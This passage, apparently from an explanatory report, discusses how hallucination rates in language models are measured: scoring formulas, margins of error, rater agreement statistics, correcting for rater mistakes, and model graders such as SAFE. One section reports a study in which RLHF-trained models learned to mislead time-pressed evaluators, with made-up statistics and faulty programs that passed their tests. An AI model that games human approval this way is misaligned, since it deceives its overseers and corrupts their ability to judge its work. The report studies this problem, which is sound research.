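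To combine the two figures, Ravichander and colleagues calculate a utility score. Let *f* be the share of unsupported units in a response. Then

utility = 1 − *f* for an answer and 0 for a refusal, if the task calls for an answer;

utility = 0 for an answer and 1 for a refusal, if the task calls for a refusal.

GPT-4 scored 1.00 on the impossible meetings, but the best score for references, 0.97, went to Alpaca 7B, one of the weakest models in the test. Alpaca supplied references for only 3% of the prompts, and 72% of those references did not exist. A high utility score on this task may reflect a general failure to produce references as much as an ability to recognise false claims.

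#### Do rankings carry over?

Ravichander and colleagues ranked the models by utility on each task. They found that the rankings for summarising and simplifying agreed closely, while the ranking for biographies agreed only partly with those for the other tasks. Rank correlation measures this agreement and is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Calculated from the published utility scores, it is about 0.9 between summarising and simplifying, 0.7 between summarising and biographies, and −0.5 between summarising and the yes-or-no questions.

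The negative figure probably reflects the design of the yes-or-no questions more than the models' abilities. The right answer was always "yes" in the set on prime numbers and always "no" in the other two sets, on US senators and flight connections. A model that answered "no" to everything would therefore get two of the three sets right without knowing anything. RedPajama 3B scored highest on this task but was among the worst at simplifying text. It may well have succeeded by habitually giving the same answer.

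Small differences on the easier tasks are also unreliable. When the researchers checked 100 of the program's decisions about summaries by hand, they agreed with 91 of them. GPT-3.5 had a hallucination score of 2% on this task and GPT-4 had 3%, a gap much smaller than the program's error rate.

Scores for separate tasks can still help developers find the cause of an error. Ravichander and colleagues searched large collections of web text for the models' mistakes. They found 21 of the 29 nonexistent packages that Llama-3-70B had imported, some of them where the name was valid because it referred to something else, such as a file in someone's own project. But when Llama models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the text often contained the right one. Removing misleading examples from the training data might reduce the package errors but would do little for the university errors. The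 effect of model size also differed between tasks that required an answer and those that required a refusal.

### The mix of questions

As with the mathematics questions in AuthenHallu, an overall rate depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions about common topics and 60% of questions about rare ones. If a share *w* of the questions are common,

overall error rate = *w* × 10% + (1 − *w*) × 60%.

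If a model hallucinates on 10% of common questions and 60% of rare ones, its overall rate is 15% on a 90:10 mix of common and rare questions and 35% on a 50:50 mix.

A better model can even look worse if it is tested on a different mix of questions. A rival that is wrong on 8% of common questions and 50% of rare ones would be more reliable on both. But its overall rate on the 50:50 test would be 29%, nearly twice the weaker model's 15% on the 90:10 test. Publishing the two category rates would prevent this confusion and let users work out an overall rate for their own mix of questions.

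An easier mix of questions may account for part of the improvement in the BBC's results, from 51% to 37%. With 22 organisations to coordinate, the EBU and BBC had to choose their questions further in advance than the BBC had in its first study. They acknowledge that this made fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to struggle with, less likely to appear. However, the first study used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which would tend to make any improvement look smaller.

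### Different leaders in different fields

In AA-Omniscience, the test of 6,000 difficult questions, Jackson and colleagues calculated a net score for each of six fields. When the test launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall and led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in the combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came 16th of 36 models overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

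A hospital choosing a model by overall rank would have picked Claude 4.1 Opus, even though Grok 4 did better on health. Jackson and colleagues reasonably recommend testing models in the field where people will use them. The hospital would also want separate figures for accuracy and guessing rate on health, since the net score combines the two. All of these models have newer successors, so which ones led is mainly of historical interest.

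### How many questions a category needs

Splitting a test into categories leaves fewer questions in each, which makes the rates less certain. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen questions wrong, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For an error rate of 30%, the margin of error is 13 percentage points with 50 questions and 3 points with 1,000. A test with 50 questions in each of 20 subjects may therefore give a precise overall rate but only a rough rate for each subject. A subject with a measured rate of 30% could easily have a true rate of 20% or 40%. The margin on the difference between two such subjects is about 18 points.

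Jackson and colleagues published a tenth of their questions and warn that this public set is too small to break results down by field or topic. Its 600 questions cover 42 topics, an average of 14 per topic, so a 30% error rate on one topic has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. The full set averages 143 questions per topic, which reduces the margin to 8 points.

The margin of error is wider for a net score, because a correct answer and a wrong one are two points apart instead of one. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, so about 31% of its answers were wrong. In a field with 1,000 questions, a similar net score would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the uncertainty, but a narrow lead in one field could still be due to chance.

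Picking out the best and worst results from many categories adds to the problem. If a model were equally good at all 42 topics, about two would still fall outside their 95% margins by chance. These apparent strengths or weaknesses might disappear with a new set of questions.

As with Full Fact's daily tests, asking the same questions again does not solve this. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found that the net scores barely changed, but a different set of questions could still produce different scores. The EBU and BBC's 2,709 answers similarly come from only 30 questions.

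### Separate scores or one overall mark

An overall mark is convenient. More importantly, if its weights are fixed, it prevents a company from advertising only the best of six category scores. Anyone choosing a chatbot also has to weigh its qualities against each other eventually, and a published formula at least lets readers criticize the weights.

Which system ranks first can depend on the formula. When Thoppilan and colleagues average the quality labels, a gain in interestingness can make up for a loss in sensibleness. In the EBU and BBC's overall figure, an answer fails if it has even one significant issue of any kind. This is a good rule for a newsroom that wants to publish answers unedited, but it gives a missing link the same weight as an invented quotation, and adding another criterion can only raise the failure rate. A reader who always checks the sources would care more about Gemini's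 14% failure rate for factual accuracy than its 76% overall.

A common objection to separate scores is that raters may not judge the qualities separately. Their impression of one quality can affect their judgement of another, which psychologists call the halo effect. A journalist who has just found a false attribution may judge context more harshly, and a rater who enjoys a witty reply may be less likely to doubt it. Confident wording can have a similar influence. If the halo effect is strong, five scores from one person contain much less information than they appear to.

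The EBU and BBC's results suggest that the effect was limited in their study. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers but the lowest rate of significant factual errors, which would be unlikely if journalists had let their verdict on sourcing determine their other ratings. A weaker effect is still possible, because Gemini also did worst on quotations and editorialising, and these totals don't show whether it deserved those scores or whether irritation with its sourcing influenced them.

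Having different people rate each quality would reduce the problem. Thoppilan and colleagues went further and measured quality and groundedness on different sets of conversations, so a rater's impression of one could not affect the rating of the other for the same reply. As a result, their scores cannot show how often a reply was both interesting and unsupported, the combination most likely to mislead a user. Measuring that would require separate groups of raters to judge the same replies.

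## How far raters agree with one another

Every hallucination rate based on human labels depends partly on who the raters were. If two careful people label the same answers differently, two chatbots rated by different people may appear to differ only because their raters do. Researchers check for this by having at least two people label the same answers and measuring how often their labels match, which they call inter-annotator agreement. When hallucinations are rare, one common measure can show high agreement while another shows low agreement for the same labels.

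### Five measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of answers that two raters label the same way. It is easy to understand, but some agreement happens by chance. Two people who each flagged 6% of answers as hallucinations at random would agree on about 89% of the answers, because both would leave most answers unflagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky matches. Let *p*<sub>o</sub> be the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. Then

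*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for anything worse. If one rater flags a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of the answers and the other a share *p*<sub>2</sub>, then

*p*<sub>e</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>).

Cohen's kappa only works for two raters, so studies with larger groups can use Fleiss's kappa, which counts the pairs of raters who agree on each answer. If two of five raters flag an answer, four of the ten possible pairs agree (one pair that flagged it and three that didn't). Fleiss's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each label. It requires the same number of ratings for every answer, which can be awkward when crowdworkers drop out.

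Krippendorff's alpha does not have this restriction. It compares the observed disagreement *D*<sub>o</sub> with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*<sub>e</sub>:

*α* = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>.

It also works for rating scales, where a 4 and a 5 are closer than a 1 and a 5.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. If *π* is the average of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, then

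AC1 = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *q*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>e</sub>), where *q*<sub>e</sub> = 2*π*(1 − *π*).

The statistician Kilem Gwet objected that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as though raters had assigned every label at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) presents this objection along with a reply from Kraemer and colleagues, who point out that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the items are nearly all alike.

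### A worked example with rare errors

Suppose two raters check the same 100 answers. Both flag 2 of them, each flags 4 others alone, and both pass the remaining 90.

| | Second rater flags | Second rater passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First rater passes | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92% of the answers. For kappa,

*p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887,

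*κ* = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

For AC1,

*q*<sub>e</sub> = 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113,

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.

Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also 0.29. On a popular scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.29 is "fair" agreement and 0.91 is "almost perfect".

Kappa is low because raters who pass nearly every answer have little room to do better than chance. These two would agree on about 89 answers by chance and they agreed on 92, so they gained only about 3 of the 11 further agreements possible. If hallucinations were as common as correct answers, the same 92% agreement would give 0.84 on both measures. Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

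Kappa can fall to zero or below even when raters agree on most items. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas as low as 0.000 where one annotator gave every item the same label. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of how models summarise legal reasoning, two annotators gave identical scores for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Both papers treat AC1, or its version for rating scales, AC2, as the more faithful measure.

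When the rare label is the one that matters, AC1 has a serious weakness of its own, because it can be high even if raters never agree on which answers get that label. If each rater in the example had flagged four answers, with none in common, they would still agree on 92% of the answers and AC1 would still be 0.91, while kappa would be −0.04.

A medical example raises the same concern. For *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. Zec and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the paradox and suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. But one rater put no trials in the community group, while the other two put four and six there, and the published figures imply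 that only one trial was on both of their lists. Someone who needed to find the community trials would therefore learn more from the kappa than from the AC1.

Raters can also disagree without it showing in the hallucination rate. Both raters in the worked example would report a rate of 6%, but the combined rate is 2% if a hallucination needs two flags and 10% if one flag is enough.

### What a study should report

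*Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends always reporting percentage agreement and a measure such as AC1 alongside kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) also suggests reporting two or more measures. For hallucination labels, the four counts in the table are even more useful, because readers can calculate every measure from them and see that when one rater flagged an answer, the other did so only a third of the time.

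A confidence interval is especially important when errors are rare. If the second rater had flagged two more of the answers the first rater flagged, and two fewer of the others, each rater would still have flagged six answers. But kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.65, and AC1 only from 0.91 to 0.95. Labelling more answers would make kappa more stable. Raters should also label independently, and researchers should calculate agreement before the raters discuss their differences.

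Verbal grades of agreement such as "fair" add little. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs for these grades were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. Geijer and colleagues say the scale is inappropriate for AC1, although *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* applies it to both kappa and AC1. Geijer and colleagues also warn that kappas from different studies can be compared only in broad terms, because kappa depends on how common each label is.

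### Why published figures differ

Raters agree most when they can see a correct answer. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for programs that detect hallucinations in Arabic. Much of its data comes from HalluScore, in which two annotators labelled 14,059 answers from 17 models as hallucinated or not. The annotators had verified answers and supporting evidence, and their kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across models.

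One question asks what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. A model answered 1945, the year he graduated from the University of Damascus. A rater who checked only the date might pass this answer. Two raters who can see the reference are much more likely to notice the false premise and give the same label.

Raters also agree more when the labels are simple. The competition's other collection, HalluTruthQA, has 4,000 questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the broad type and 0.80 for the detailed type. This comparison is better evidence than most because all three labels describe the same answers. Expertise probably also helped, since a specialist in each subject verified the questions and reference answers and settled disputes between the two research assistants who reviewed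 them.

*PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly high agreement, with an AC1 of 0.89 for answers and 0.91 for summaries, but these figures are harder to interpret. Language models wrote false answers and summaries in Persian, and three people labelled 4,000 of each as hallucinated or factual. An item stayed in the test if at least two of the three called it hallucinated, which left 3,829 answers and 3,917 summaries.

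The researchers chose AC1 because it is less sensitive to such a lopsided split. But by the standard formulas, their counts imply a Fleiss's kappa of only about 0.2 to 0.4 for the answers and 0.1 to 0.3 for the summaries. The raters seldom doubted that a deliberately falsified item was false, which the researchers needed to know before using it in a test. Their agreement on these items is much weaker evidence that they would agree on which answers were false in an ordinary mix of true and false ones.

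Raters agreed far less on UPHELD, a collection of conversations by professional scriptwriters. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had models write the next turn and asked five people to compare it with the scriptwriter's. The raters judged whether the two turns had the same content and style, and whether the model's turn was a reasonable continuation. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33.

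These labels do not measure hallucination, and unanimity among five people is hard to reach. If each rater independently had a 76% chance of choosing the usual label, two raters would both choose it 58% of the time, but all five would do so only 25% of the time. Even so, a kappa of 0.33 is low. Judging whether two replies sound like the same person is partly a matter of taste, and raters have no reference that would settle it.

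Subasic and colleagues simplified the labels after pilot studies. They cut the style scale from five levels to three because participants found it confusing, and they replaced ranking with a yes-or-no judgement because participants struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. Raters agreed most on the random replies and the paraphrases of the scriptwriter's own words, both included as checks, which suggests that they disagreed mainly about less obvious cases.

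Agreement on authentic chats, such as those in AuthenHallu, is likely to fall between these extremes, because many of their claims can be checked but have no prepared answers. The studies differ in language, task and number of raters, so their figures cannot show how much each factor affects agreement. Even so, a kappa of 0.95 on questions with verified answers does not reliably predict how well people would agree on an ordinary conversation.

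### Plausible errors are harder to agree on

Agreement may also depend on which model wrote the answers. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested whether models invent Persian idioms and proverbs. In one task, models had to supply a real idiom for a given meaning. In another, they had to find a Persian equivalent for an English idiom. Two native speakers labelled each reply as correct, as a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or as hallucinated, meaning no such idiom exists.

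Some hallucinations are easy to spot, such as "a mouse in a haystack", which one model offered when asked for an idiom about someone who feels superior to others. Others are nearly correct, as when one model changed "strictness" to "beating" in the classical Persian proverb that a teacher's strictness is better than a father's love. The researchers argue that stronger models produce more of these borderline cases, and that this lowers agreement between annotators.

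The table gives their results for translation, with the models in order of how often they hallucinated.

| Model | Hallucinated | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 90.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31% | 91.2% | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 92.2% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 88.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76% | 89.1% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94% | 95.9% | 0.58 |

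Qwen3-235B hallucinated most and had the highest percentage agreement, which fits the researchers' explanation. But DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma3-27B also hallucinated far more than GPT-4.1, and the annotators agreed slightly less on their output. When the task was to find an idiom from its meaning, annotators agreed on 91.5% of GPT-4.1's replies, more than for any other model except Qwen3-235B. They agreed least on DeepSeek-V3's replies, at 83.5%, although it hallucinated more than twice as often as GPT-4.1. With about 200 replies per model, agreement near 90% has a margin of error of about four points, so most of these gaps could be due to chance.

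Kappa shows the opposite pattern, with Qwen3-235B lowest on both tasks, partly because of the same paradox. When 94% of a model's translations are hallucinated, two annotators would agree on almost 89% of them by chance, compared with about 50% for GPT-4.1. Neither measure alone can therefore show whether the stronger models' errors were harder to judge. A fairer test would give annotators replies from each model with the same proportion of hallucinations.

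The biographies that Min and colleagues studied support the idea better, because their raters agreed less often on claims from Perplexity, the most accurate system, than on those from InstructGPT, the least accurate. Agreement by chance would have been more common for Perplexity, because a much larger majority of its claims were supported. Some of the gap may still come from disagreements about loosely relevant material in Perplexity's biographies.

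If plausible errors do divide raters, human labels will become less reliable as models improve. The problem would be worst when comparing small and large models, because raters would be more likely to miss the large model's errors and so overrate it.

### How often researchers report agreement

Schmidtová and colleagues found no agreement figure in 27 of the 64 human evaluations they reviewed. Of the rest, they classed agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in only 2. They suspect that researchers often leave agreement out when it is low, perhaps because they fear that reviewers will reject the paper. If so, published figures overstate how well people agree about hallucinations.

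Only 22 of the evaluations described any quality assurance, such as training annotators or testing their understanding. The most common method was a small pilot study, and five evaluations used more than one method. Written guidelines were available for 46 evaluations, but only six provided examples. One of the papers used a standard reporting sheet.

Only seven of the reviewed papers checked the output against outside knowledge. Nearly half of the evaluations concerned summaries, where raters usually compare the output with a supplied document, while six concerned dialogue and six question answering. The literature up to 2024 therefore contains little evidence about how far raters agree on closed-book answers, for which they have to find their own sources. In the review itself, one person extracted the details from each paper and two of the researchers rechecked them, but nobody measured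 agreement.

Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that researchers always report agreement, describe their quality assurance and consult a standard reporting sheet. They also ask reviewers not to reject a paper for low agreement if the researchers took proper precautions and discussed the result. They think that low agreement can reflect ambiguous or difficult items rather than careless raters, and that researchers should publish it because it shows where the task is hard.

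Kappa can be low because the task is hard or because a rater was careless, and the pattern of disagreement helps to tell which. A rater who differs from everyone else on all kinds of items probably misunderstood the instructions or rushed, but if the whole group splits over the same few items, those items are probably ambiguous. Subasic and colleagues found that an automatic yes-or-no judge agreed with the raters' most common score 93% of the time when all five had given it, but only about 76% of the time when just two had. This is what one would expect if some items were harder than others.

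### Agreement does not make the labels right

High agreement shows that labels are reliable, meaning that similar raters with the same instructions would probably assign them again. The labels may still be invalid, meaning that they don't measure what the researchers intended. For example, two raters who trust the same outdated web page can both give an answer the same wrong label.

Raters can also agree because they follow the same debatable rule. HalluScore's annotators did not count hedged mistakes as hallucinations, but under HalluTruthQA's guidelines any response with an incorrect claim counts as one. The same hedged answer could therefore receive opposite labels in the two collections, even though kappa was above 0.9 in both. The competition's organisers still combined the collections for one of its tasks.

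*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) tested how such differences develop. Six pairs of researchers started from the same one-sentence definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, and each pair wrote its own guidelines for rating chatbot replies on these qualities from 1 to 5.

Two of the pairs followed a strict procedure. Both members rated the same 50 replies separately, then spent up to 30 minutes discussing their disagreements. They rated those replies again, in a new order, until their average kappa reached 0.7, and then moved on to 50 new ones. Agreement fell at first on the new replies because they included borderline cases that the pair had not discussed, but both pairs eventually reached 0.7 again. The other four pairs took new replies after every discussion, and none reached 0.7.

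Raters in each of the two successful pairs agreed more with their partner than with the other pair. The pairs had settled borderline cases differently. For information content, one pair scored how specific a reply was, while the other considered its length and whether it was factually correct, so a detailed falsehood could score well with the first pair and badly with the second. The pairs agreed more closely on appropriateness, because both took it to mean roughly that a reply made sense in context.

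Lee and colleagues then gave the guidelines to crowdworkers. The table shows kappa for workers who used the same guidelines and for those who used different ones.

| Guidelines | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both workers used the first pair's | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both workers used the second pair's | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One worker used each | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

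Workers generally agreed less when they used different guidelines. But on information content, workers who shared the first pair's guidelines agreed less than workers who used different ones. The researchers' own high agreement evidently depended partly on hours of discussion that the written instructions did not capture.

The raters did not label hallucinations and the chatbots are now old, so the numbers are weak evidence about current hallucination studies. Lee and colleagues also cite SummEval, an earlier study of summaries in which crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with each other and experts agreed well with each other, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers record the discussions in which they settle borderline cases and publish the resulting rules in full, so that others can judge whether the rules measure the right thing.

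## Rater mistakes and the use of models as graders

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, points out that common biases in reasoning can lead every annotator to the same mistaken judgement. To find out how often raters are right, researchers have to compare their labels with something more dependable, such as the judgement of a specialist who had plenty of time.

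### Correcting a rate for raters' mistakes

A rater can miss a hallucination or raise a false alarm by flagging a sound answer. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that raters catch 80% of the wrong answers but also flag 5% of the sound ones. They will report a rate of

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875,

or 8.75%. These raters label 94% of the answers correctly, yet more than half of their flags are false alarms, because there are so many more sound answers to make mistakes about.

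Let *p* be the true error rate, *s* the share of wrong answers that raters catch and *f* the share of sound answers that they flag. The reported rate is

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

which rearranges to

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

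To estimate *s* and *f*, specialists have to recheck a sample of answers, including some that the raters passed. When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on *f*. In this example, changing the estimate of *f* from 5% to 3% would give a corrected rate of 7.5%, and changing it to 7% would give 2.4%. The correction also widens the margin of error. With 1,000 answers, the reported 8.75% has a margin of about 1.8 points, which grows to 2.3 points after the correction even if *s* and *f* are known exactly.

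Comparisons between models are biased when raters catch a larger share of one model's errors than of the other's. Suppose a small and a large model are both wrong 20% of the time, but raters catch 90% of the small model's errors and only 60% of the large model's, because the large model's errors are more plausible. If raters never mark a correct answer as wrong, they will report error rates of 18% for the small model and 12% for the large one. The large model will seem to hallucinate a third less often, although the true rates are equal.

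Hiring more raters of the same kind would only make these misleading figures more precise. Correcting both figures with the average catch rate of 75% does not help either, because it gives 24% and 16%. The researchers would need a separate estimate of *s* for each model.

### Confident wording hides factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a response's tone affects how many factual errors raters find in it. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered questions such as how to make sloe gin. Hidden instructions varied the style of the responses. One told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another to sound cautious and uncertain, as if they did not know the topic.

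Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions checked 1,500 responses for seven types of error and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
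|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the cautious and assertive styles in opposite orders. Even if every error the crowdworkers flagged was real, they caught only about 57% of the errors in cautious responses and 9% of those in assertive ones. The cautious responses probably did contain fewer errors, because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

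Judging from the percentages, the researchers probably checked only 50 to 60 responses in each style themselves, so their 24.6% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the difference between their assertive and cautious rates could be due to chance. They could also recognise the styles as they read, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Neither problem could plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

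Lack of time probably explains many of the crowdworkers' mistakes. They earned 60p for each pair of responses and typically made over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. The students who checked claims for HalluHard needed about five minutes for a single claim. In less than three minutes, a crowdworker can look up very little and may well judge a response by how sure the writer sounds.

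In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses beside the wrong prompt to check their attention. The crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. This is a clear case of the halo effect, and much stronger evidence for it than the journalists' ratings of news answers.

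### Training on human approval

If raters miss certain kinds of error, a model that learns from their approval may learn to make more of those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training in which developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings.

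In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

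Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers, because other people had worked them out without a time limit or written thorough tests for the programs.

They used three training signals. For the passages, one signal came from people's judgements of similar arguments and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' replies. The third, for programming, rewarded the model if its program passed two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

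| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate before → after | Share of wrong outputs they approved before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' performance on the tasks, but evaluators approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training, and the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 59% to 35%. If the true error rate stayed at 40% and there were no false alarms, that change alone would lower the reported error rate from 24% to 14%.

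The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. In one example, a model used made-up statistics to argue for the wrong answer to a question about funding academic journals. An evaluator agreed, citing the statistics as the reason. The trained models also wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of.

Evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so their mistakes were not simply due to less effort. A few gullible people cannot explain the result either, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward signal, made more mistakes after the model was trained. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

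The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people could read in three minutes. The experiment therefore applies best to raters who cannot check everything, and it may overstate how easily a model could mislead someone with more time. The models, with about 7 billion parameters each, are also small and old by today's standards. But paid raters often work in a hurry, and a developer who judged this training by human approval alone would have considered it a success.

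### Time, search access and expertise

Neither of these studies varied the time limit alone, so they cannot separate the effect of hurry from that of limited knowledge. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) does not separate them either. In it, 468 crowdworkers and OpenAI's o3 model rated how well 900 responses supported the user's ability to make decisions. Agreement with the average human rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.58 for o3, while individual crowdworkers' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. When the researchers examined disagreements, they tended to side with o3, and they suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time. The ratings did not concern facts, so this is only indirect evidence about hallucination.

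The evidence on search access is better. Zhao and colleagues had three people label 786 claims from biographies, using the whole internet. An automatic version of FActScore, which checks each claim only against the person's Wikipedia page, matched their majority verdict on just 70% of the claims. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page does not support this claim, but the film's page does. A careful person limited to Flaherty's page would also have to reject the claim, so more expertise or time would not have helped.

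Some errors can only be caught with knowledge that is hard to find. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher who is not widely known, asked dozens of models for his biography and checked the results. An outsider could easily find some of the mistakes, such as the wrong university for his doctorate. But one model credited him with a tool that his former students had built without him, and another gave him an interest in photography. An outsider could easily accept the first claim and would probably have to mark the second as unverifiable, whereas he knew that both were false. A benchmark about one person can't rank models reliably, but it shows how much a rater's own knowledge can add.

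### Does SAFE beat human raters?

Since careful checking takes so long, researchers increasingly use a model grader, a language model that labels another model's answers. SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, is an influential example for long answers. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the answer into separate claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the title.
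3. It sets aside claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It searches Google for evidence on each remaining claim, with five queries by default.
5. It reasons about the search results and decides whether they support the claim.

As *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the method, each claim ends up as supported, irrelevant or unsupported.

VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE gave the same label as human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. Min and colleagues had collected the human labels for FActScore. The DeepMind researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. They concluded that such systems can achieve "superhuman rating performance", at about a twentieth of the cost.

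If those 100 disagreements were typical, SAFE was right and the human label wrong on about 21% of all the claims, while the reverse was true of at most 7%. This advantage is large even allowing for the margin of error of about eight points on the 76%. But checking only disagreements misses claims that both got wrong, so it does not show how accurate SAFE is overall.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" here might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker". This is a little unfair to the FActScore raters, who were freelance fact-checkers, but the objection still matters because nobody compared SAFE with specialists who had ample time. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found similar problems with other human baselines. In one test of word meanings, the human score of 80% came from people who were not lexicographers and did not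 see the list of senses they were supposed to tell apart.

A more serious problem is that SAFE and the human raters used different evidence. The FActScore raters used only English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the rest of the web. If a true claim was missing from Wikipedia, a rater and SAFE could disagree about it even though both had followed their instructions. Someone who then checked only whether the claim was true would side with SAFE. Some of SAFE's advantage may therefore come from the Wikipedia-only rule rather than human carelessness.

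SAFE looks less impressive when compared with people who have full internet access. It agreed with the majority verdict of Zhao and colleagues' annotators on 84% of the claims. The researchers' own checker, which looks at Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search if that fails, agreed on 89% and cost $0.07 per answer, compared with $0.49 for SAFE. They found that Google's short extracts often lacked context and that extra searches tended to return duplicates or distracting material. SAFE is probably more accurate than hurried raters who have only one source, but these results do not show that it is more accurate than a small group of people who can search freely.

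### The same answers under two definitions

Even a very capable grader will give misleading labels if its instructions define hallucination differently from how the researchers do. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured this effect on 900 answers, which came from three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answering the same 300 questions from existing tests. One person labelled all the answers and a second independently labelled 300 of them. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.81.

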